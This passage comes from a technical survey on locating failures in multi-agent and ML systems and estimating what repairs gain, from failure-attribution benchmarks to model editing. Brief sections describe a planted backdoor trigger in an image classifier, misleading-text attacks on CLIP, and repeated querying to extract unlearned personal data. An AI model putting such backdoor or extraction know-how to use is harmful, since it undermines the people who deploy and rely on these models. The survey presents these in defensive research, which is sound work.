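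Zhang and colleagues also planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They used the more than 2,000 labelled runs from the two methods to train a model with 8 billion parameters. On Who&When, without being given the correct answers to the tasks, the model identified the right step in 37.3% of runs from automatically built systems and 20.7% of those from the hand-built one. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. The smaller model was better at identifying the agent, at about 64% on both parts of the dataset compared with 50% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.

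In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues gave the small model's explanations to multi-agent systems as feedback for their next try. Performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2% over three rounds, whereas feedback from an existing critique method using GPT-4.1 made performance worse. The explanations therefore helped, but they may not have identified the right step, because advice can be useful even when the diagnosis is wrong.

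Planting errors avoids some of the uncertainty about labels. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its software creates each one by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. The dataset keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, so every failed run has a successful version (*ReCast*, 2026). Some runs still have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

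Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, or at least different from them. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove information from the dataset that revealed where the errors were. *LongRCA Bench* instead collects 1,140 failures that occurred without any planted error. Its labels are more realistic in that respect, but they are harder to verify because these failures have no matching successful run to compare against, as planted errors do.

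### Recording what each component received

Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make it impossible to locate the error reliably in at least 21% of its runs. If an agent ignores a customer's debts, for example, the log may not show whether it received that information.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems: one that assembles a new team of agents for each task, a single programming agent with separate planning and tool-using parts, and Magentic-One. Each run includes every component's inputs and outputs, the system's settings, and a working copy for replay. Before discussing their differences, the annotators agreed moderately well on which step was decisive (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat better on which component was responsible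 (0.72).

Chen and colleagues gave a language model different amounts of this information, along with the correct answer to each task:

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full record raised accuracy on steps by 13 points. Replay added another three, or six more runs out of 220. Without the correct answers, replay helped even less, raising accuracy from 26.1% to 27.6%. For a team that saves only outputs, better logging is the obvious place to start, since it is also simpler to build than a system that can restart from any step.

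The small gain from replay is consistent with DoVer's results because the two tests measure different things. DoVer succeeds if an edit fixes the run, even if editing another step would have worked just as well. On TraceElephant, the model must identify the step that the annotators chose, and the definition they used to choose it depends partly on whose job it was to catch the error.

### Checking that the replay matches the original run

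These tests all assume that the rerun differs from the original only in the edit. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this assumption on a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored them, and continued with a fixed list of actions so that no language model could add variation.

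The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, the differences disappeared. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would have missed the problem.

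This experiment doesn't show that earlier replay studies reached wrong conclusions, because none of the differences changed the final result. However, it didn't test an agent that reacts to a failed tool, which might behave very differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend reporting how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. They found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and TraceElephant.

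To do this for the wrongly refused applicant, the bank could restore the system to its state just before the lookup, run it from there several times with the wrong debts and several times with the right ones, and compare the approval rates. The runs with the wrong debts should reproduce the refusal. If some of them end in approval, the wrong debts alone do not explain the original result.

Restoring the state must also undo anything the error changed outside the log. Suppose the lookup tool passed on the wrong debts and also saved them to the customer's record. If the engineer corrects the tool's message but not the record, a later component may read the false debts again. The run would then still fail, and the engineer would wrongly clear the lookup tool of blame.

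## Measuring what a repair would gain

Finding the component that caused a failure doesn't show how much the whole system would improve if someone repaired it. Let V be the system's average performance over the inputs it normally handles, such as the proportion of applications that the bank decides correctly. The repair value of a repair r to part i is

V(system with part i repaired by r) − V(system as it is)

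A removal effect compares the current component with no component, while a repair value compares it with a better one. Suppose the bank decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. To remove a component, the bank replaces the component's figure for every applicant with the same typical value.

| Component | Correct decisions without it | Correct decisions now | Correct decisions with a perfect version |
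|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 700 | 900 | 910 |
| Lookup tool | 880 | 900 | 940 |

Removing the document reader reduces the number of correct decisions by 200, compared with 20 for the lookup tool. But the reader already works well, so perfecting it adds only 10 correct decisions, while perfecting the lookup tool adds 40. Removing the lookup tool has a small effect partly because the tool makes so many mistakes.

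The average has to include cases the system already gets right, because a repair can break them. DoVer edits and reruns failed runs, so it can show that a change fixes a failed run, but not whether it would break runs that succeeded.

### Attributing errors instead of outputs

Most attribution scores explain a model's output whether or not the output is right. Suppose an applicant's file correctly records a low income, and the applicant should score 40. The model starts from 60, subtracts 20 for the income and adds 10 because the file overstates the applicant's length of employment, for a result of 50. Income affects the output more, but it moves the score toward the correct figure, while the employment error moves it away.

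Attributing the error shows this. Without either feature, the score would be 60 and the error would be 20 points. With both, the error is 10 points. Adding income reduces the error by 20 points and adding the employment record increases it by 10, regardless of which is added first.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, extend this calculation to a whole dataset. Their method, SAGE, uses the value function

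v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

where Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss (a measure of error), f_S is the model's average output given only the features in S, and f_∅ is its average output when it knows no features. The Shapley formula then divides the total reduction in loss among the features. Calculating the shares separately for each example and averaging them gives the same result.

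Covert and colleagues show that no feature of the best possible model can have a negative SAGE value under squared error or cross-entropy, two common measures of loss. A clearly negative value is therefore a sign that the model is misusing the feature, perhaps because the feature's data have become corrupted.

Attributing the loss can also reveal faults that total loss hides. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a test of this on a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take. Deliberately swapping the labels of two rooms made no visible difference to the model's overall error, but clearly changed one room's share of the loss. The share for general anaesthesia also spiked during one period, which exposed a temporary data fault that nobody had recognised.

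However, an input's share of the loss still doesn't measure what repairing it would gain. Suppose the applicant who should score 40 has a false debt instead of the employment error, and it lowers the score from 40 to 30. If the calculation adds the debt first, the score moves from 60 to 50 and the error falls by 10. If it adds the debt after the income, the score moves from 40 to 30 and the error rises by 10. The debt's average share is therefore zero, although correcting it would remove the entire error. This happens because the calculation compares the false debt with an ordinary debt rather than with this applicant's true debt.

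SAGE has other limits as a guide to repairs. Its conditional version, like other conditional Shapley values, can credit a feature that the model never uses, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out. SAGE also keeps the trained model fixed, according to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), so it doesn't predict what would happen if engineers cleaned up a feature and retrained the model.

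### Correcting each part of a captioning system

A direct way to estimate a repair value is to have people do a component's job and see how much the final output improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a system that writes captions for photographs. The system has three components:

- A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture, each with a confidence score, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
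- A language model turns those words into 500 likely captions without seeing the picture.
- A reranker compares the captions with the picture and chooses one.

Nushi and colleagues took 1,000 images and paid online workers to correct each component's output. For the detector, workers added missing objects and activities and removed false ones. For the language model, workers marked captions that were badly worded or described implausible situations, and the researchers removed them. For the reranker, workers chose the best captions from its top ten. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and workers rated the final caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it 4 or 5.

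| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, so they would have started with a repair worth about two thirds as much as the best one.

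Improving the reranker can only help so much, because it can only choose from the captions it receives. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption in the top ten, so even a perfect reranker could choose a suitable one for only 80.8%. Correcting all three components exceeded this limit because the earlier corrections put better captions on the list.

The small gain from repairing the language model applies only to the repair that the workers simulated. They could remove bad captions but not write new ones, and most captions with language mistakes had other problems too. A language model that also used the picture might bring a much larger gain. Nushi and colleagues suggest that designers could test changes of this kind.

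#### Gains that don't add up

The three separate gains sum to 27.5 points, 1.6 less than the joint gain. This suggests that some repairs help more in combination, though a difference of 1.6 points on 1,000 images could also be chance. The small difference could also hide larger interactions that cancel out, since some pairs of repairs may help each other while other pairs fix the same captions. The reported results do not include repairs to pairs of components, which are needed to check this and to calculate Shapley values for the three components.

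Some correct repairs made the captions worse. Correcting only the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting its activities as well lowered it to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities gave 57.1%, slightly below the starting point. The drops were small, at 11 and 7 images. In one case of a harmful repair, the detector had wrongly reported a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model produced a worse caption that added a person to wear the glasses, apparently because it gave a bear with glasses a low probability.

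*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses this case to explain why repairing learned components is riskier than repairing ordinary software. In a tax program, each component has a specification that determines the right output for every input. Fixing one component may expose a bug in another, but it should not make the whole program less correct. The components of a captioning model have no such specifications. The later ones only have to work well on the inputs they usually get, and may have learned to compensate for common mistakes in those inputs.

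The breakdown by type of correction also shows which repair to attempt. Removing false detections raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding missing words raised it only to 58.5%. An engineer working on the detector should therefore focus on reducing false detections.

### What a perfect repair overstates

The workers' corrections simulate components that make almost no mistakes, which engineering teams can't count on building. The 15.8-point gain from the reranker assumes one that chooses captions as well as a group of people does. The test may also favour the reranker, because workers chose its captions directly and workers' judgement was also the measure of success.

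Assuming perfect repairs overstates the gain from fixing two components together even more than the gain from fixing one. Suppose an applicant's file has errors in both income and debt, and the bank approves the loan only if both are corrected. Perfect repairs to the document reader and the lookup tool would get every such applicant approved. If each repair instead removed half of its component's errors, independently of the other, only a quarter of these applicants would have both figures corrected. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the human corrections.

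The simulation can also understate a gain because it leaves the other components unchanged. After actually improving the detector, the designers could retrain the language model on the better word lists, which might prevent mistakes like the one with the teddy bear.

### Supplying correct outputs in language-model pipelines

Researchers now run similar tests on systems that retrieve documents and use a language model to answer questions from them. When the test questions come with known sources and intermediate answers, a program can supply the correct output of any stage, so the test needs no human workers.

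*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to answer questions about a simulated shop. The answers require linking information from database tables, from text such as customer reviews, or from both. The system plans its steps, chooses which sources to search, uses the result of each search in the next and writes an answer. Choi and colleagues gave the system one kind of correct information at a time. The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the eight groups of questions.

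| Correct information supplied | Two steps, tables | Two steps, text | Three steps, text | Three steps, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 40.0% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Which sources to search | 52.7% | 43.8% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| The plan | 69.0% | 32.9% | 25.0% | 44.4% |
| Intermediate answers | 46.9% | 44.2% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| All the evidence | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.7% |

The model answers almost every question correctly when given all the evidence, so reading the evidence and writing the answer are not the problem. No other correction comes close to this result. However, the bottom row shows the gain from repairing everything before the final step, not just the search tool, because a model that has all the evidence doesn't need the plan, the choice of sources or the intermediate answers.

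Supplying correct information also sometimes lowers accuracy. A correct plan reduces it from 40.0% to 32.9% on two-step text questions, and correct intermediate answers reduce it from 56.1% to 46.9% on two-step table questions. Some of this may be chance, since accuracy on all two-step questions varied by about four points across five ordinary runs. It may also happen because later stages work best with the kind of input they usually get, as in the captioning system.

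The gain from repairing retrieval depends heavily on the model that reads the results. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) agrees with Choi and colleagues that retrieval is the main limit. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for models of up to 7 billion parameters. On questions that the largest of them could not already answer, guaranteeing that the passage contained the answer raised accuracy by only 6.6 points, from 8.0% with ordinary retrieval to 14.6%. In *ExplicitLM* (2025), which tested a model with a built-in memory, perfect retrieval added 2.11 points on average. The gain shrank with more training data, apparently because better-trained models had learned to cope with imperfect retrieval.

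These tests can also supply information that no real component could produce. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, gives agents the relevant files, the useful types of tool, a short plan or a map of the evidence that includes intermediate results. It describes the results as diagnostic upper bounds, not as a way to deploy the agents. The same caution applies when researchers guarantee good retrieval to study a later stage. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) always includes a document containing the answer, and notes that other factors may matter more in practice, where retrieval often misses such documents.

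#### When a correct output gains nothing

A substitution that brings no improvement is harder to interpret than one that does. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) examines an investment agent that trades in a simulated market and contains no language model. A detector estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, a generator simulates possible returns for that state, and an allocator chooses the investments. The paper measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility.

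Alzahrani gave the generator the true state of the market instead of the detector's estimate. Although the detector was poor at recognising crises, this changed the ratio by only 0.041, with a margin of error of 0.153. The change was small because, even with the true state, the generator's simulated returns reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Replacing the generator's output with past returns from the correct state raised the ratio from 0.465 to 1.141.

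In the present system, repairing the detector has no measurable value. It might have considerable value once the generator is repaired, so Alzahrani records the detector's importance as unresolved. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found a similar obstacle in a system that sends some questions to a more thorough retrieval method and then answers them again. Choosing those questions perfectly closed 9.4% of the gap to the best attainable result, compared with 10.4% for the system's existing rough rule. Better choices had little effect because the second answer captured only 21% to 39% of the thorough method's benefit.

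The actions available to a system also limit how much a repair can gain. When Alzahrani allowed only two portfolios, perfect knowledge of the market's state raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.07 over the best fixed mixture, with a margin of error of 0.08. Allowing a separate portfolio for each state increased the gain to 0.28.

A better score for a component doesn't guarantee a better system either. In another experiment, the generator reproduced 47% of the difference between rising markets and crises before a repair and 186% after it. The repair corrected the direction of the difference but greatly exaggerated its size. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.075, with a margin of error of 0.174, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair helped.

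### Swapping in better models

Engineers can test upgrades that already exist instead of estimating the gain from a perfect component they can't build. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with CapaBench, a benchmark for agents with four modules. A planning module breaks the task into steps, a reasoning module decides what to do next, an action module carries it out, and a reflection module looks for the cause of any failure. At first, a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, runs all four.

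Yang and colleagues then replace the small model with a stronger one in every possible combination of modules, 16 in all, and measure the success rate of each. They use Shapley values to divide the total gain among the four modules. A module is "absent" here when it still uses the small model, so the shares describe the gain from an upgrade and not the effect of removing a module. They tested nine replacement models on more than 1,500 tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five kinds of task, with the shares in percentage points:

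| Tasks | Small model in all modules | Claude in all modules | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket ordering | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Formal proofs | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |

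The action module gets most of the credit in mathematics and formal proofs, while the reasoning module gets most of it in operating-system tasks. An engineer could reasonably use these results to decide which module to examine first for each kind of task.

Yang and colleagues go further and claim that modules with high Shapley values consistently improve performance when combined. To test this, they built agents that use the model with the highest share for each of the four modules. The next table compares these mixed agents with the best single-model agent. Coq, Lean 4 and Isabelle are languages for writing proofs that a computer can check.

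| Tasks | Best single model | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Navigation | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Ticket ordering | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Algebra | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Algebra and geometry together | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Proofs in Coq | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Proofs in Lean 4 | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| Proofs in Isabelle | 74.8% | 78.4% |

The mixed agent usually wins. It solved four more algebra problems out of 250, but its combined score for mathematics implies that it solved only about 79% of the geometry problems, compared with 86.4% for Qwen2.5-32B alone. Its results on proofs differ from the best single model's by two to four problems out of 111. On robot cooperation, Claude has the highest share for every module, so the "mixed" agent is just Claude and the comparison can't test whether mixing models helps. Yang and colleagues also chose the best model for each module and tested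 the combinations on the same tasks, which favours the mixed agent.

No one could have predicted the failures from the shares, because each share is calculated from combinations of a single strong model with the small default model. None of the 16 combinations pairs one strong model's reasoning with another's actions, so the shares don't measure how well the two work together. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models in the geometry agent may have worked together poorly.

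The shares can also mislead someone who wants to upgrade only one module. On algebra, Claude's planning module has a share of 2.1 points. Yet using Claude in the planning module alone lowers the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, a result that Yang and colleagues mistakenly describe as an improvement. With four modules, the Shapley formula gives a weight of only 1/4 to the effect of upgrading a module on its own, and 3/4 to the effects of upgrading it when at least one other module already has the stronger model.

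Shares also depend on the default model. Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked how often pairs of replacement models kept the same order. The order held in 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection, where chance would give 50%. This tests whether the benchmark ranks models consistently for a given module, but an engineer deciding where to put a better model needs to know whether the modules within an agent keep their order, which wasn't tested.

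The 16 success rates are more useful for that decision than the shares calculated from them. An engineer who can upgrade one module should compare the four single upgrades with the current agent, and an engineer who can upgrade two should compare the six pairs.

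## Changing the part of a model that an attribution points to

An engineer can replace the model in one module of an agent with a stronger one, but an attention head or layer inside a model has no ready-made replacement. To repair a fault there, the engineer has to delete components or change their weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Many methods locate the components that carry the unwanted behaviour and change only those, assuming that those components are the best place to change the behaviour.

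This assumption combines the claim that changing the located component works with the claim that it works better than a similar change elsewhere. Most of the evidence for the assumption supports only the first claim.

### Deleting the components that COAR finds

Some of the most direct evidence comes from COAR, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing random groups of components. For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues use it to explain the margin, which is the logit for the correct label minus the highest logit for any other label, so it is positive when the model is right. In one test, they set a random 5% of an image network's 22,720 filters to zero and recorded the margin, repeating this 100,000 times for each image. On new random removals, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time.

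To turn these scores into a repair, Shah and colleagues choose target images, whose results they want to change, and reference images, whose results should stay the same. If wᵢ is the amount that component i adds to an image's margin, the component's editing score is

τᵢ = (average wᵢ on targets − average wᵢ on references) / standard error of the difference

Deleting the components with the most negative scores should raise the margin on the targets while having little effect on the references. Making a model forget something involves deleting the components with the most positive scores instead.

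Deleting three filters corrected the label of one photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set in this way, one at a time, with a median loss of 0.2% in accuracy. The set contains 50,000 images, so a typical edit could lose up to about 100 right answers to correct one image. Many of these corrections would therefore do more harm than good when judged by repair value, which is based on the whole system's performance.

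Repairs aimed at a whole group of images have a better case:

| Target images | Components deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chain-link fence", a class to forget | 8 | 66% | 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% | 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| Worst group in CelebA | 26 | 47% | 85% | Overall accuracy fell by 5% |
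| Images with a backdoor trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% | Under 1% on images without the trigger |
| Images with misleading text added by computer | 300 | 51% | 89% | None on images without text |
| Photographs of objects with real misleading text | The same 300 | 54% | 86% | – |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the models relied on a cue that usually worked, such as gender when predicting hair colour, and did badly on the groups where that cue failed. The backdoor was a blue square that the researchers had added to half the training pictures of airplanes. Adding the square to other pictures made the model misclassify them. The misleading text, such as the word "taxi" on a household object, caused errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions.

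No edit in the table deleted more than about 1% of a model's components, and the last five rows needed only 10 to 20 examples of each kind. The backdoor repair used pictures with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger looks like. The table compares each edited model only with the original, so it doesn't show that these components were the best ones to change. Shah and colleagues think deletion is probably not the most effective way to edit a model.

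Later studies that found the components in other ways support the results on misleading text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each attention head's attention went to the part of an image that contained writing. They then deleted heads in that order, skipping any whose deletion did not help on images with misleading text and stopping when the loss on ordinary images reached 1%. Deleting at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy by up to 22% on a version of ImageNet with added text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP, with losses of up to 1% on ordinary images. Its method keeps the heads it finds but turns their attention away from the image.

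Hufe and colleagues' procedure tests each deletion before accepting it, which makes the repair more reliable but provides less evidence of how good the original ranking was. For subgroups, *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that changing one weight gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among the methods it compared. These results support COAR's general approach to misleading text and subgroups, but they provide no evidence about its repairs of single errors or backdoors.

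### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The best-known evidence against the assumption comes from attempts to change facts in language models. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that locates a fact by damaging the input and then restoring internal values. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
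2. Add random noise to the numerical codes for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original values at one word and a few neighbouring layers.
4. Record what fraction of the lost probability returns. This is the tracing effect.

Averaged over many facts, effects among the MLP layers were largest in the early ones. ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, uses this result to decide where to edit. By default, it edits layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

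Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also helps choose which layer to edit for an individual fact. They used ROME to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly with a falsehood, trying the edit at nine different layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

Contrary to the assumption, editing layer 6 did not work better for the facts that tracing places there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

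These figures need some care because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But the finding doesn't depend on ROME's high success rate, as it also held for other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to reworded prompts, and for another model and dataset. Across all the editing methods and tasks that Hase and colleagues tried, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variance in success. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added no more than 3.2 percentage points.

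The link between tracing results and editing success barely changed when the editing task was to erase a fact, strengthen it, or replace it with the answer that the noisy prompt produced. It partly returned in a task called fact forcing, which keeps the noise in the prompt and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance in editing success on this task, compared with 1.5% in other experiments. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

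Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three prompts about the Eiffel Tower for which tracing placed the knowledge of "Paris" at layers 16, 12 and 20. An edit has to work for every wording, so a single trace is not enough to decide where to make it.

#### Averages are a better guide than single facts

Some newer studies do find that tracing helps. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a looser match in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject,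 and edits also worked best in early-to-middle layers. But the two ranges overlapped only partly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them.

These studies compare average effects at different locations, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing one fact predicts how well an edit of that fact will work. Both findings can be right, because tracing many facts may identify a good default layer even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose a better layer for editing it. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing that the last word of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits there.

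Using tracing to choose which layers to edit can bring only a small gain over a simple default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of a model that handles images and text. Tracing raised the success rate of edits from 94.8% to 95.2%. One measure of generalisation rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but one measure of how well the edits preserved other knowledge fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

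### Edits that work in many places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show why a successful edit at a located component may not be good evidence that the location was right. They studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads and an existing method for making its answers more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads where the classifier works best, and adds a fixed adjustment to their outputs.

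With that adjustment, editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16. Wang and Veitch then looked for the best edit at each location by training the adjustments on pairs of true and false answers. Training the chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads together, but training random heads often worked just as well. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the crude edit used the same measurements as the search that picked them, and so suited those heads.

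Editing sixteen heads at once might give an editor too much freedom, so they repeated the test with 24 randomly chosen heads, editing one at a time. Five of them worked as well as training the whole model, and none of the five had been especially good at separating true answers from false ones. An experimenter who compared the located heads with just one of these 24 would have had a 79% chance of picking one that did worse, and might have concluded that the located heads were special.

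### When training moves the components

Engineers also use localisation to decide which weights to fine-tune, or train further on a particular task. They find the task's circuit and train only those weights, hoping to improve performance on the task without damaging other abilities. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the circuit describes the model before training, while the repair depends on which components the model will use for the task afterwards.

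Researchers fine-tuned all the weights of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and recomputed the circuits during training. The circuits changed considerably, even for a task on which the model already scored over 85%. Attention heads changed much more than MLP blocks.

The next test was to train the 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. One version trained every component, one trained only the 800 in the arithmetic circuit, and one trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Both restricted versions beat full training, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. Limiting the number of trainable components seems to have helped more than choosing the right ones. A larger circuit beat a random set of the same size, perhaps because it included more of the components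 that would later be needed for the task.

Chen and colleagues suspected that localisation had looked successful elsewhere because researchers mostly tested it on knowledge, which depends more on the slow-moving MLP blocks. They checked this by making a model unlearn both biological knowledge and the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. In the table, "forgotten" is the error rate on the material to unlearn, and "kept" is accuracy on the science questions.

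| Components trained | Biology: forgotten | Biology: kept | Pattern: forgotten | Pattern: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random set | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

For biology, the circuit beat the random set by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on keeping. For the pattern skill, the differences were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. This fits the explanation, but the biology gain is small, and one task of each kind is too few for a general rule about knowledge and skills. Full training also kept slightly more of the other knowledge than the circuit did. The result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' work on facts, because it concerns a whole body of knowledge rather than the best layer for one fact.

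Timing seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues took the circuit from a fine-tuned model, then trained only those components from the start, arithmetic and science accuracy both improved substantially. This requires training the model twice, so it is better as a test of the explanation than as a practical method. They suggest using gradients to predict where a circuit will move.

### Why the results differ

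An attribution should guide a repair better when the repair makes the same kind of change that the attribution measured. COAR measures the effects of deleting components and then deletes some of them. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring an internal value, whereas ROME writes new content into a layer's weights. Fact forcing, where the link between tracing results and editing success partly returned, is the editing task most like tracing. Hase and colleagues erased facts by training the weights to make the true answer less likely, so their erasure was also a form of rewriting, unlike COAR's deletions.

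An edit can fail even when it targets the right part of the model. Park and Jo found that edits to LLaDA worked 92% of the time when the new answer was a single token but only 27% of the time when it was four tokens long. The edits were fitted to a blank answer, so they often stopped working once the model had filled in some of the tokens. Fitting them to partly filled answers as well, at the same layers, raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73%.

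Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information in others, including earlier ones. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, the bank could add 10 points to the scoring model's output for the applicant whose score fell from 60 to 50 because the lookup tool attached someone else's debts. The loan would be approved without any change to the lookup tool, but the false debts would still be in the file, and the letter writer could still repeat them.

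Whether such an override is good enough depends on the purpose of the repair. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested this for unlearning. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, and restricted the training on each group of people to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Because they knew which weights stored the details, they could measure how well three existing unlearning methods targeted those weights. The best method for removing email addresses scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

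That method, SimNPO, nevertheless stopped the smaller model from revealing the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the true locations and scored 0.915. But when the researchers trained the edited models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times, the method given the true locations leaked the fewest. SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for numerical details, however, and another method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

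Where an edit is made may hardly matter to someone who only wants different answers, but it seems to matter more to someone who wants the information gone. Boglioni and colleagues had to put the information in known places to show this, and they acknowledge that an ordinary model may spread it too widely for a precise edit.

Deleting heads can also fail to remove a behaviour because backup heads sometimes take over. Scores from the intact model are poor at finding these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares each head's effect before and after the main heads are deleted, which raised the accuracy of identifying backups in one model from 0.665 to 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. An engineer who deletes a component should therefore score the remaining ones again before concluding that the behaviour is gone.

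### Side effects of shared components

A component that carries an unwanted behaviour usually has other functions too. Deleting CLIP's text-reading heads protects it from misleading labels but also makes it worse at reading accurate ones. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. A model that identifies skin lesions probably doesn't need to read text, but one that sorts packaged food may need to.

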